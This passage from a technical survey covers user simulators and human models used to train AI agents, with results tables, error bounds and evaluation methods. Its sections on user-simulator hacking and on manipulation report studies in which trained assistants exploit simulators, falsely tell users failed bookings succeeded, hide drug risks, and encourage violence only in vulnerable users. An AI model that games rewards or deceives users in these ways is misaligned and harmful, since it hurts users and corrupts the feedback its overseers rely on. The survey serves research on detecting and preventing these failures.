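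### Using the simulator's own rating as the reward

A judge model reads a conversation from outside, and running one is expensive. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators that rate the assistant themselves. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply, which the assistant never sees. It has five parts:

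- a thought in the first person about whether the reply was what the user wanted;
- a rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect);
- whether the reply followed the user's instructions (yes, no or partially);
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral);
- a summary of any complaint or compliment in two to five words.

In one example, a user trying to build a browser extension gets an unhelpful reply and writes only "try something different". The hidden evaluation of that reply is a rating of 2 with the complaint "Misunderstood my setup". During training, the assistant's reward is the average of these ratings over the conversation.

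WildChat contains what users wrote but not what they thought, so Naous and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to infer how users evaluated the assistant's replies. For each reply, Gemini read the conversation through the user's next message and inferred what the user had probably thought. This produced 238,636 evaluations. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of three sizes to write the evaluation and then the user's message.

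Rank correlation measured how closely the ratings matched a reference. It is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The reference was either Gemini's labels for WildChat conversations kept out of training, or people's own ratings of 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The prompted models had instructions to act as a user and rate each reply, but no extra training.

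| Simulator size (parameters) | Prompted, Gemini's labels | Trained, Gemini's labels | Prompted, people's ratings | Trained, people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training improved the match with people's ratings at every size, although the gain for the largest model could be chance.

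Naous and colleagues tested the ratings as a reward by training a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to three exchanges. All the simulators had 4 billion parameters, and the separate judge had 14 billion. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements.

| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
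| Prompted | Its own rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fitted, no hidden evaluation | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fitted, with hidden evaluation | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fitted, with hidden evaluation | Its own rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Dropping the judge cut compute by 55% with no loss in score for the fitted simulator with hidden evaluations. A smaller judge wasn't a good alternative, since a 3-billion-parameter one left the assistant at 34.8%. But using the prompted simulator's own ratings reduced compute by just as much, so the saving comes from removing the judge, not from the special training.

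All five methods raised the quality score by 11 to 13 points, with only 1.7 points between the best and the worst. The reported variation comes from sampling each finished assistant's replies three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. With a separate judge, the fitted simulator without hidden evaluations beat the prompted one by 0.8 points, whereas Suh and colleagues found a gap of 4.9 between comparable simulators. The gap may be smaller here partly because the conversations were shorter, which gave a role-player fewer turns in which to drift away from how people behave.

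Naous and colleagues didn't test the assistants with people. Gemini also judged the WildBench replies, so an assistant trained on ratings that imitate Gemini's might have an advantage in that test.

### How far Gemini's labels reflect what users felt

Gemini's labels are guesses from indirect evidence. It labelled about 85% of the reactions neutral, a label that covers anyone who moved on without comment, whether they were satisfied or had given up. The last reply in a conversation has no label because no message follows it, even though a bad reply may be why the user left.

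The labels also depend heavily on the user's next message. When Naous and colleagues asked Gemini to rate replies without seeing that message, its ratings correlated at only 0.49 with its earlier labels. A trained simulator has to rate the reply before the next message exists, so a correlation of 0.45 may be close to the best it could achieve.

The comparison with people's own ratings matters more. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that the simulator's and the person's ratings favoured the same one of two conversations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a useful signal over many thousands of conversations, as long as the errors are random. But training compares different replies to the same request, and these may be harder to rank than conversations about different tasks. Larger trained simulators matched Gemini's labels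 more closely but didn't match people's ratings any better, which suggests that some of what they learned is specific to Gemini.

Some of the errors are clearly systematic. On held-out conversations, the trained simulators criticised the assistant in only 55% to 60% of the places where the real user had. The hidden evaluation made this slightly worse, since simulators fitted without one did so in 59% to 62%. An assistant trained with such a simulator gets too little practice at dealing with complaints.

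Even a perfect record of users' satisfaction could reward a confident wrong answer as highly as a correct one, because users can't always tell the difference. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only what an ordinary user could notice at a glance, such as the format or a missing part of the answer, and to ignore errors the user couldn't have known about. This makes the simulator more realistic, but its ratings have the same drawback. For factual questions, a developer would need to combine the ratings with a separate check of whether the answer is true.

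### User-simulator hacking

An assistant can also learn to exploit its simulator even when the simulator doesn't set the reward. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this user-simulator hacking in *LOGIGEN*. Their agents handle customer-service tasks such as booking a business trip under company rules. A program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one and rewards the agent for getting closer, so the agent can't earn reward just by pleasing the simulated user. But it can still learn which questions make a particular simulator reveal extra hints.

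Zeng and colleagues trained two agents, using the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to simulate the user for both. They changed only the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. At 0.1, the simulator nearly always used its most probable phrasing, while at 1.0 its messages varied much more.

The agent trained with the predictable simulator learned faster and earned more reward. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With GPT-4.1 as the user, the score of the agent trained with the more varied simulator held steady or rose, and eventually became the higher of the two.

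The first agent's test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek still played the user. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have picked the wrong agent. Zeng and colleagues believe that the first agent had learned to draw favourable responses from DeepSeek, but it could also have adapted too closely to one style of message. No people took part, so the scores show a decline only with another simulated user.

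Testing with several simulators can introduce errors. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with a learned user simulator, tests them with five other language models as users. One of these, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user in a persuasion task. The program recorded the refusals as scores of zero, although they reflected the simulator's behaviour rather than the agent's ability.

Simulators that agree too easily cause a similar problem. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that prompted simulators often accept wrong answers or reveal the right one too early. They compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter assistant. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a reference text.

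| Training | Document editing (out of 100) | Maths tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Live conversations with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Live conversations with a fitted simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at document editing. In maths, it helped almost as much as training with the fitted simulator, and the difference was within the variation between repeated tests.

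The fitted simulator's training data came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, although the paper describes the simulator as calibrated to human behaviour. The same model, rather than a person, played the user in the final tests, so the results show only that it helps to practise with a simulator that resembles the test user.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm an inaccurate simulator can do. Let δ measure how far the simulator's probabilities for the next message are from a real user's (the sum of the absolute differences), and suppose it is the same at every exchange. If a conversation has *H* exchanges and the reward at each is at most *R*, then

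|reward with people − reward with simulator| ≤ *R* × δ × *H*(*H* + 1)/2.

Going from 5 exchanges to 10 raises the last factor from 15 to 55, because an early mistake affects every later exchange. The formula assumes the assistant can earn reward at every exchange. In the paper's experiments, it earned reward only at the end, and the same reasoning then gives a limit that grows in proportion to *H*. The formula also describes the worst case, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

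### Training simulators to pass for real users

One remedy is to make the simulator more realistic. Behaviour cloning rewards a simulator for predicting the exact message a user wrote, although the same person could reasonably have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward it for messages that a judge can't tell from the real one. The judge model sees the user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next, one real and one generated. Its score *s* runs from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the generated one does. The simulator's reward is

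(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, which means the judge can't choose, earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or more earns 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing by seeming even more human than the real user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added this cap after early versions learned to do that.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real message from similar pairs. These are the shares of judgements in which people chose the generated message:

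| How the simulator was trained | Chat with an assistant | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for fooling the judge | 57% | 50% |

If people couldn't tell the generated messages from the real ones, they would choose the generated one half the time. They chose the new simulator's chat messages 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, so those messages seemed more human than the real ones. The cap was meant to prevent this, but the paper treats a higher percentage as better. On Reddit, the new reward clearly improved on behaviour cloning but did no better than rewarding similar content.

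The test also covers only one message at a time, always following messages from a real person. A simulator could pass it and still drift or give in too easily over a whole conversation, just as a cloned Overcooked player can predict single moves well but get stuck during a game. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report no assistants trained with their simulators, so it is still unknown whether this kind of realism makes a simulator a better practice partner.

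### Revising the simulator as the assistant changes

Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator that is realistic at first can become less so as the assistant is trained. Their simulator learned from conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. As the new assistant changes, it leads conversations into situations the recorded users never faced. The simulator may respond unrealistically in these situations, and the assistant can learn to exploit those responses.

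The most direct proposal is to let people talk to the partly trained assistant, add those conversations to the data and fit the simulator again. The new data show how people respond to the current assistant, but collecting them requires some of the human involvement that simulation was supposed to avoid. Another option, which requires less new human data, is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two, so that errors have less time to build up. However, the assistant might then never learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question at the start.

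*EAU* (2026), short for "environment-agent-user co-evolution", automates the revision. While the assistant trains, another AI agent reads its practice conversations and training statistics, and can change the simulator, the tasks and some training settings. The method targets simulators that leak answers, ignore their instructions or give unreliable rewards. A leaked answer is visible in the transcript, so the reviewing agent has a good chance of catching it. But practice conversations contain no new evidence about people, so the agent would need recordings of real users to discover, for example, that the simulator is more patient than they are.

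## How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

Suppose the human model in the two-job kitchen predicts that the human will fetch onions 80% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The agent fetches the plate, expecting to average 0.8 a round, but averages only 0.4. Fetching onions would have averaged 0.6. If the true figure had been 60%, the prediction would still have been 20 percentage points too high, but fetching the plate would have been the right choice, so the error would not have lowered the agent's average.

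An error in the human model therefore reduces task reward only when it changes what the agent does. In this kitchen, that happens when the predicted and true percentages are on opposite sides of 50%, so predicting 51% when the truth is 49% does more harm than predicting 95% when the truth is 55%.

The error can reach the agent in two ways. If the human model is the practice partner, the agent learns the wrong job even without a bonus. If the agent practises with real people, the model only supplies a bonus, equal to the predicted probability that the human takes the other job. With a weight of β on the bonus, the plate is worth 0.4 + 0.8β and onions are worth 0.6 + 0.2β, so the plate, which is the wrong job, is worth more only if β is above one third. Lowering the weight or using potential-based shaping helps only with errors in the bonus.

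### How a small error can spread through a game

In a longer game, such errors compound, but a standard result limits the total damage. Let *e* be the largest error the model makes in any situation, measured as total variation: the biggest gap between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of outcomes. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, then for any policy

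|expected total with the person − expected total with the model| ≤ γ × *e* / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.99 and *e* at 0.05, the limit is 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0001 = 495. But an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the result guarantees nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the figure is so high. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step, so after 20 steps it has misplaced all of it and the count keeps rising. They track the overlap instead. After *t* steps, the model and reality still agree on at least (1 − *e*)^*t* of the probability, which gives a limit of

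1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*)) ≈ 83.

They also prove that no smaller limit is possible. In their example, a player earns 1 point at every step forever, but the model includes a 5% chance per step of falling into a state that earns nothing. The player's true discounted total is 100, and the model's estimate is about 17. A cloned cook that sometimes gets stuck for the rest of the game causes much the same error.

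An agent that picks the policy the model rates highest can lose up to twice this amount, because the model may overrate that policy and underrate the one that is actually best. Guaranteeing a loss of less than half the maximum would require *e* to be below about 0.0034 in every situation, which is unrealistic for a model of people. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how developers train the model. It proposes a minimax objective, which aims to reduce the model's worst error instead of its average error.

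Errors do less damage in most tasks than in the worst case. Each round of the two-job kitchen starts afresh, so an error of 0.05 can lose at most 0.1 a round, or 10 points out of 100. Errors in the reward formula also add up more slowly than errors in the partner's behaviour. If the practice partner is perfect and only the reward is wrong by up to 0.05 a step, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error in the total to 5.

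### Rare actions and log-probability rewards

That limit of 5 assumes the reward is off by only 0.05. Many intrinsic rewards use the logarithm of a probability, which turns small errors in the probabilities of rare actions into large errors in the reward.

Suppose a curiosity reward is −ln *p* when the human takes an action that the model gave probability *p*. If the true probability is 0.5 and the model's is 0.491, the reward is wrong by about 0.02 nats. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model's is 0.001, the reward is wrong by 2.3 nats, more than 100 times as much, although the model is off by 0.009 in both cases. If the human takes an action that the model gave a probability of zero, the reward is infinite.

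Behaviour cloning is least reliable for actions that people rarely take, because the recordings contain few examples of them. An action that people take once in a thousand steps appears about 36 times in 36,000 recorded timesteps, and those examples are spread over many different situations.

Suppose an agent's reward is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the human's action. If the human takes a rare action 1% of the time but the model predicts 0.1%, the agent gets 6.9 nats instead of 4.6 each time the action occurs. This error would add only about 0.02 nats a step on average if the action stayed that rare, but the agent can gain more by provoking it. A reward of +ln *p* for predictability instead makes the agent avoid harmless situations in which the model assigns a low probability to what the human does.

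One fix is to mix the model's prediction with a 1% chance of a random action. With six possible actions, no probability can then fall below about 0.0017, and the curiosity reward can't exceed 6.4 nats. However, the reward no longer distinguishes well between an unusual action and a nearly impossible one.

### Situations that nobody recorded

The limits above require *e* to hold in every situation, but a test on recordings covers only situations that people reached, as the Hanabi models showed. A half-trained agent creates situations that are not in the recordings, for example by standing in front of a pot for a whole minute. The human model's next move may then be meaningless, and so may any bonus computed from it.

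The typical symptom is a sudden breakdown in play, often a freeze or a loop. A developer can find the first timestep where a game leaves the recorded situations and compare the agent's results before and after it.

### An average that fits nobody

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 when it and a human player fetch different items, and 0 otherwise. Two thirds of players fetch onions 90% of the time, and the rest do so 15% of the time. A single model fitted to all players predicts that a player will fetch onions 65% of the time, so the agent always fetches the plate. It averages 0.9 with the first group and 0.15 with the second. Fetching onions would have averaged 0.85 with the second group.

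The average score over all players is 0.65, as the model predicted, so the problem is visible only in the scores for individual people, which fall into two clusters. Fitting the model to more players of the same kinds doesn't help, because the 65% figure is already correct as an average.

### People who adapt

An accurate model of a person can also become inaccurate over time. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that helps someone who is still learning how much weight to give each piece of information. Even if the algorithm's estimate of the person's weights is exact at the start, it becomes inaccurate as the person learns.

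People may also behave differently because a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone. The robot would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A human model fitted to people working alone would miss this kind of teaching.

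Adaptation shows up over repeated games with the same person, as the model's predictions get worse from the first game to the last. The team's score may rise or fall. If the human in the kitchen notices that the agent always fetches the plate and starts fetching onions every time, the model's predictions become less accurate but the team does better.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Some assistants use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. The assistant can then pursue that reward on the person's behalf. The inference requires an assumption about how people act given what they want, usually noisy rationality, meaning that people are more likely to take better actions. If the assumption leaves out something that affects behaviour, the inferred reward will wrongly reflect its effects. For example, if a cook keeps forgetting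 finished soup, a program that assumes competence may infer that the cook doesn't want the soup served.

If the inferred reward treats people's mistakes as things they want, an agent can look competent while it helps them repeat those mistakes. The reward fits the recorded behaviour well but leads to strange choices in a new kitchen where the old mistakes no longer make sense.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the assumed human model has to be. They first showed that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they can construct a hypothetical human whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed ones but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

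In Hong and colleagues' example, the human chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines which numbers the human prefers. When the parameter is near zero, the human is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that the human hardly ever chooses a number in it, so the model is almost perfect on average. But the one recorded action happens to lie in the interval, so using the model to infer the parameter from that action gives the wrong answer. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

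Their second result is more hopeful:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The error bound requires the action probabilities to change smoothly and consistently as the reward changes, and *c* measures how strongly they do. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the KL divergence to a hundredth reduces the upper limit on the error only to a tenth.

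They tested this in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning. Smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a model to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As they mixed more of this imitated behaviour into a model of a near-perfect player, the inferred position of the landing pad steadily became more accurate.

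The last test was favourable because each new model was correct in more respects than the one before. In practice, a developer trying to improve a human model may fix one error and introduce another. The program also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be numerically close but rank every policy in opposite orders. For example, this happens if one reward gives +0.001 for serving a soup and the other gives −0.001. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

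By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor that the program attributes to the person can lead to an error of at least 0.5, which means the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. The error can be this large because of potential-based shaping. Adding a potential-based bonus to a person's reward doesn't change their behaviour, however large the potential, as long as the bonus uses their own discount factor. A program watching them therefore infers the same reward with or without the bonus. But if the program uses a slightly different discount factor, the bonus no longer cancels out, and a large enough one changes which policies are best. An arbitrarily small error about how actions affect the world can have the same effect, but misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does not.

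These are worst cases over every possible reward function, including ones with enormous potentials that no cook has. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' good results when only one number was unknown. Inferring which soup a person wants from their behaviour is much less risky than inferring everything they care about.

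Correcting the behavioural assumption is hard too. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program can't learn both a person's reward and their biases from one set of recordings just by preferring the simplest explanation. Even with a correct assumption, several rewards can fit the behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this ambiguity.

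It is also hard to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person's choices gradually approach the best possible. In general, an observer can then work out which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how much they mind the others. A kitchen assistant might learn that someone prefers to plate the soup themselves without learning whether they would mind the assistant plating it when they are busy.

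### An agent that seeks out the model's flaws

Training compares many strategies and keeps those that score best with the human model, so it favours strategies whose scores with the model are too high. Suppose 20 strategies would all earn 0.5 a round with people, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.69 on average. With 1,000 strategies, it will be about 0.82, although the chosen strategy would still earn 0.5 with people.

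More training therefore makes this problem worse. The training score keeps rising while the score with people, or with other human models, levels off or falls. User-simulator hacking in conversational assistants is an example.

### Changing the person to raise the reward

An agent can also earn more reward by changing the person's preferences. Suppose someone prefers tomato soup, and the agent can satisfy them 60% of the time. If they preferred onion soup, it could satisfy them 90% of the time. If ten ruined tomato soups are enough to change their mind, then over 100 soups an agent rewarded for satisfaction does better by ruining the first ten, which lets it satisfy them 81 times, than by always doing its best, which satisfies them 60 times.

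An agent can't learn this strategy from a cloned model with fixed habits, but it can from a more realistic model that adapts to the agent. Parekh and Losey describe a mild version with their tower-building robot. The robot gets more reward for blocks that are easy for it to reach, so it learns to act in ways that lead the person to choose those blocks. This influence comes from maximising the robot's own reward, without anyone programming it in. It is harmless when the person doesn't care which block they use.

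Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the stakes are higher. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

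- When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to rate it badly.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, it learned to leave out the risks. In this simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.
- When users in therapy-like conversations wanted approval for violence or drug use, it learned to encourage them.
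- It agreed with users' political views, even extreme ones.

The second case is closest to the soup example because the assistant raised its later ratings by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to respond that way.

In a later experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, and the rest were likely to prefer good advice. The assistant learned to identify the vulnerable users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Even a small minority is enough to make harmful replies worth learning, because the assistant can choose a different reply for each person. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while good advice earns 0. An assistant that can't tell users apart would average −0.96 by giving everyone the harmful reply. One that can tell them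 apart would average +0.02 by giving the harmful reply only to vulnerable users and good advice to everyone else.

The obvious precautions worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although it improved the assistant's results on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when all simulated users were vulnerable.

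The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are or how real ones would respond. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

Later work with real feedback found similar but milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on a model of users' ratings significantly raised positive feedback in live tests, but also created ways to game the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers the development of conversational characters for a live product, found that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the models reward flattery. People seldom give one for a clarifying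 question, so the models favour long answers over asking one.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. It leaves open whether real people would discourage fabrication more than simulated ones do, since they can check claims against what they know. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends a separate model for each person, which would avoid relying on an average that fits nobody. But it warns that such a model would also reveal which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person, and that a system could gradually shift the person's preferences to suit its own objective. So far, there is better evidence that assistants learn to game people's ratings than that they change what people want.

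### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model people. It discusses future AI with general abilities at or above human level, but several of its arguments also apply to simpler agents.

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that human approval is a less independent check on an AI's work when the AI has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the plan. A plan that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transport but nothing about people, whereas an AI that has learned what people approve of may have tailored the plan to the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares with past exam papers, which makes the exam score a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.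 For a similar reason, developers test Overcooked agents with human models that were not used in training.

They also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that contains information about human preferences. A bug that reverses the sign of a puzzle-solving reward makes the system fail to solve puzzles, but if the reward is based on what people want, the same bug makes the system pursue what they least want. In 2019, while OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model on people's ratings, a code change reversed the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to score lowest.

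Two further, more speculative worries are that a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the second risk is only slightly higher with human models than without. Neither worry seems pressing for a network that outputs probabilities for six cooking actions.

They acknowledge strong objections. It is hard to specify a useful task without any information about what people want, and even a puzzle reveals something about the person who wrote it. Human models may also be the best way to do many jobs.

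Garrabrant debated the question with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant had refined his view that modelling people is "close" to manipulating them. He meant mainly that someone inspecting the system would find it hard to tell the two apart, whereas it should be easier to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people.

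Shah agreed that manipulation is a risk but thought it depends mostly on the system's task, and less on whether people supply the feedback. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also pointed out that keeping a system ignorant of people means giving up human oversight of how it reasons, because the system would learn about people from their feedback. Garrabrant replied that both risks deserve work and that far fewer researchers were working on systems without human models.

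An agent that shares a kitchen with someone has to respond to what they do, so it needs some model of them. Even Zhang and colleagues' agent, trained without human data, learned to predict what would happen next with different partners. But a designer can limit what the model covers. Predicting whether someone will fetch onions gives an agent little power to manipulate them. Caution matters much more for an assistant that models a user's beliefs and emotions and is rewarded for their approval.

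### Ensembles, pessimism and uncertainty about the person

An ensemble is a group of human models, each fitted to different players or from a different random start. If their predictions for a situation differ, the program can treat them as unreliable and reduce the bonus there. This helps most in situations that nobody recorded, where the models often extrapolate differently. It doesn't help when the models share an error, for example because none of them can learn or because every recorded player misjudges gravity.

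A pessimistic agent judges each action by its result under the least favourable model. Suppose five models predict that the human will fetch onions 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the agent can also do both jobs alone, slowly, for a reward of 0.5 a round. Fetching the plate earns 0.7 on average across the models but only 0.4 under the last one, so a pessimistic agent works alone. This gains it 0.1 a round if the true figure is 40% and loses it 0.2 if the true figure is 70%. If those are the only two possibilities, pessimism gives a higher expected reward only when 40% is more than twice as likely as 70%. Pessimism makes more sense when a wrong guess could hurt someone than when it would only waste food. It can also make an agent useless as a partner, since working alone is often the safest choice.

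A third approach keeps several possible models of the partner and learns which one fits. In the kitchen example, two thirds of players fetch onions 90% of the time and the rest do so 15% of the time. If a new partner fetches a plate in the first round, the probability that they are in the second group rises from 33% to 81%. The predicted chance of onions falls from 65% to 29%, and the agent switches jobs after one round. This approach depends on the real person resembling one of the models. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, goal inference failed when the true goal was missing from the list of candidates.

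In the theory of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent's reward is the person's own reward. The agent doesn't know this reward and must learn about it, so it has a reason to ask questions and watch for hints. But the theory assumes that the person's preferences are fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent changes them. In practice, the agent also receives a number computed from ratings or predictions instead of the person's true reward, and it can raise that number by manipulation.

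Another option is to limit how hard the agent can optimise a doubtful reward. *CharacterFlywheel* now uses its models of user reactions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. In the earlier example, where every strategy is worth 0.5, the highest-scoring of four strategies would be overrated by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.32 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

Parekh and Losey offer a guarantee that doesn't require an accurate human model. They use the rewards their robot earns with a sample of partners to calculate a minimum for its expected reward with new partners, and this minimum holds with a chosen probability. The new partners have to come from the same population as the sample, so a result for university students wouldn't cover factory workers.

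## Testing with unseen models and with people

A developer can judge an added reward with five tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. An agent that fails an early test may not be worth testing further. But people sometimes work better with an agent than models of human behaviour do, so only the last test, which uses people, can show conclusively whether the reward helps.

### The order of tests

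The first test scores the agent on task reward alone. This shows how well the agent does the job, but not whether the added reward helped.

Next, the developer trains the same agent without the added reward, using the same human model, training time and amount of tuning. Both versions need several training runs, because chance affects the result of each run and extra test games can't average out that effect.

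If the agent trained with the reward outperforms the one trained without it, the reward helped, though perhaps only by making the agent try more things. Researchers can check this by training a third agent with the same reward, but computing it from the human model's predictions for a randomly chosen moment in another game. If the third agent does as well as the first, the information about people made no difference.

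All the versions of the agent then play with models of human behaviour that were not used in training. This can reveal an agent that has learned quirks specific to its practice partner. However, two models cloned in the same way share some faults, such as not learning during a game, so the test can miss an agent that relies on those faults.

The fourth test therefore uses partners of a different kind. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tests Overcooked agents with a program from an earlier study, whose designers tuned its settings to match human data. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also pair their agent with partners trained by rival methods. If an agent keeps its advantage when its partners change in these ways, the advantage is less likely to come from a flaw in one human model. But in *Coding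 Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) warn that partners can be varied and new to the agent without resembling anyone it will meet in practice.

The last test is with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of Hanabi, notes that how well AI agents play with one another may not predict how well they cooperate with people. Even a test with people covers only the participants and the time they spent playing.

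### What to record besides the score

The score may not show which player is adapting. In the 2019 Overcooked study, when people stepped aside for the rigid self-play agent, they kept the score up but did all the adapting.

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes two levels at which cooks have to coordinate. They can duplicate a job, for example by both fetching a plate when only one soup is cooking, or they can bump into each other. Useful measures include:

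- **Idle time**, when a player stands still although there is useful work to do. An agent that blocks the doorway would show up here, in the human's idle time.
- **Collisions per soup served.** An agent can avoid collisions by staying in a corner, so this needs to be read alongside its idle time.
- **Changes of plan**, such as when the person puts a plate down unused or turns back halfway. Some are sensible reactions to events, so the useful figure is the difference between two agents.
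- **Whether the person would choose the agent again.** *CooT* (2025) asks players to rank the agents, which they know only by hat colour.

Zhang and colleagues also check how well their agent predicts its partner, by comparing the network's predicted position for the partner with the partner's actual move. Prediction accuracy can help explain a score but isn't a substitute for it.

### The Hanabi challenge

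In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues launched the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which gives every research team the same held-out human models. They built four of these "human proxies", two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player Hanabi, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. The players all followed the H-group conventions, a shared set of strategies that includes how to read hints. Each proxy is a cloned model refined with a KL penalty.

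Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in several ways:

- Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the human average of 23.1. The three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2, about two points below people.
- The move a person actually made was among the proxy's four most probable moves 95% of the time with two players. With three players, it was among the top six 87% or 88% of the time.
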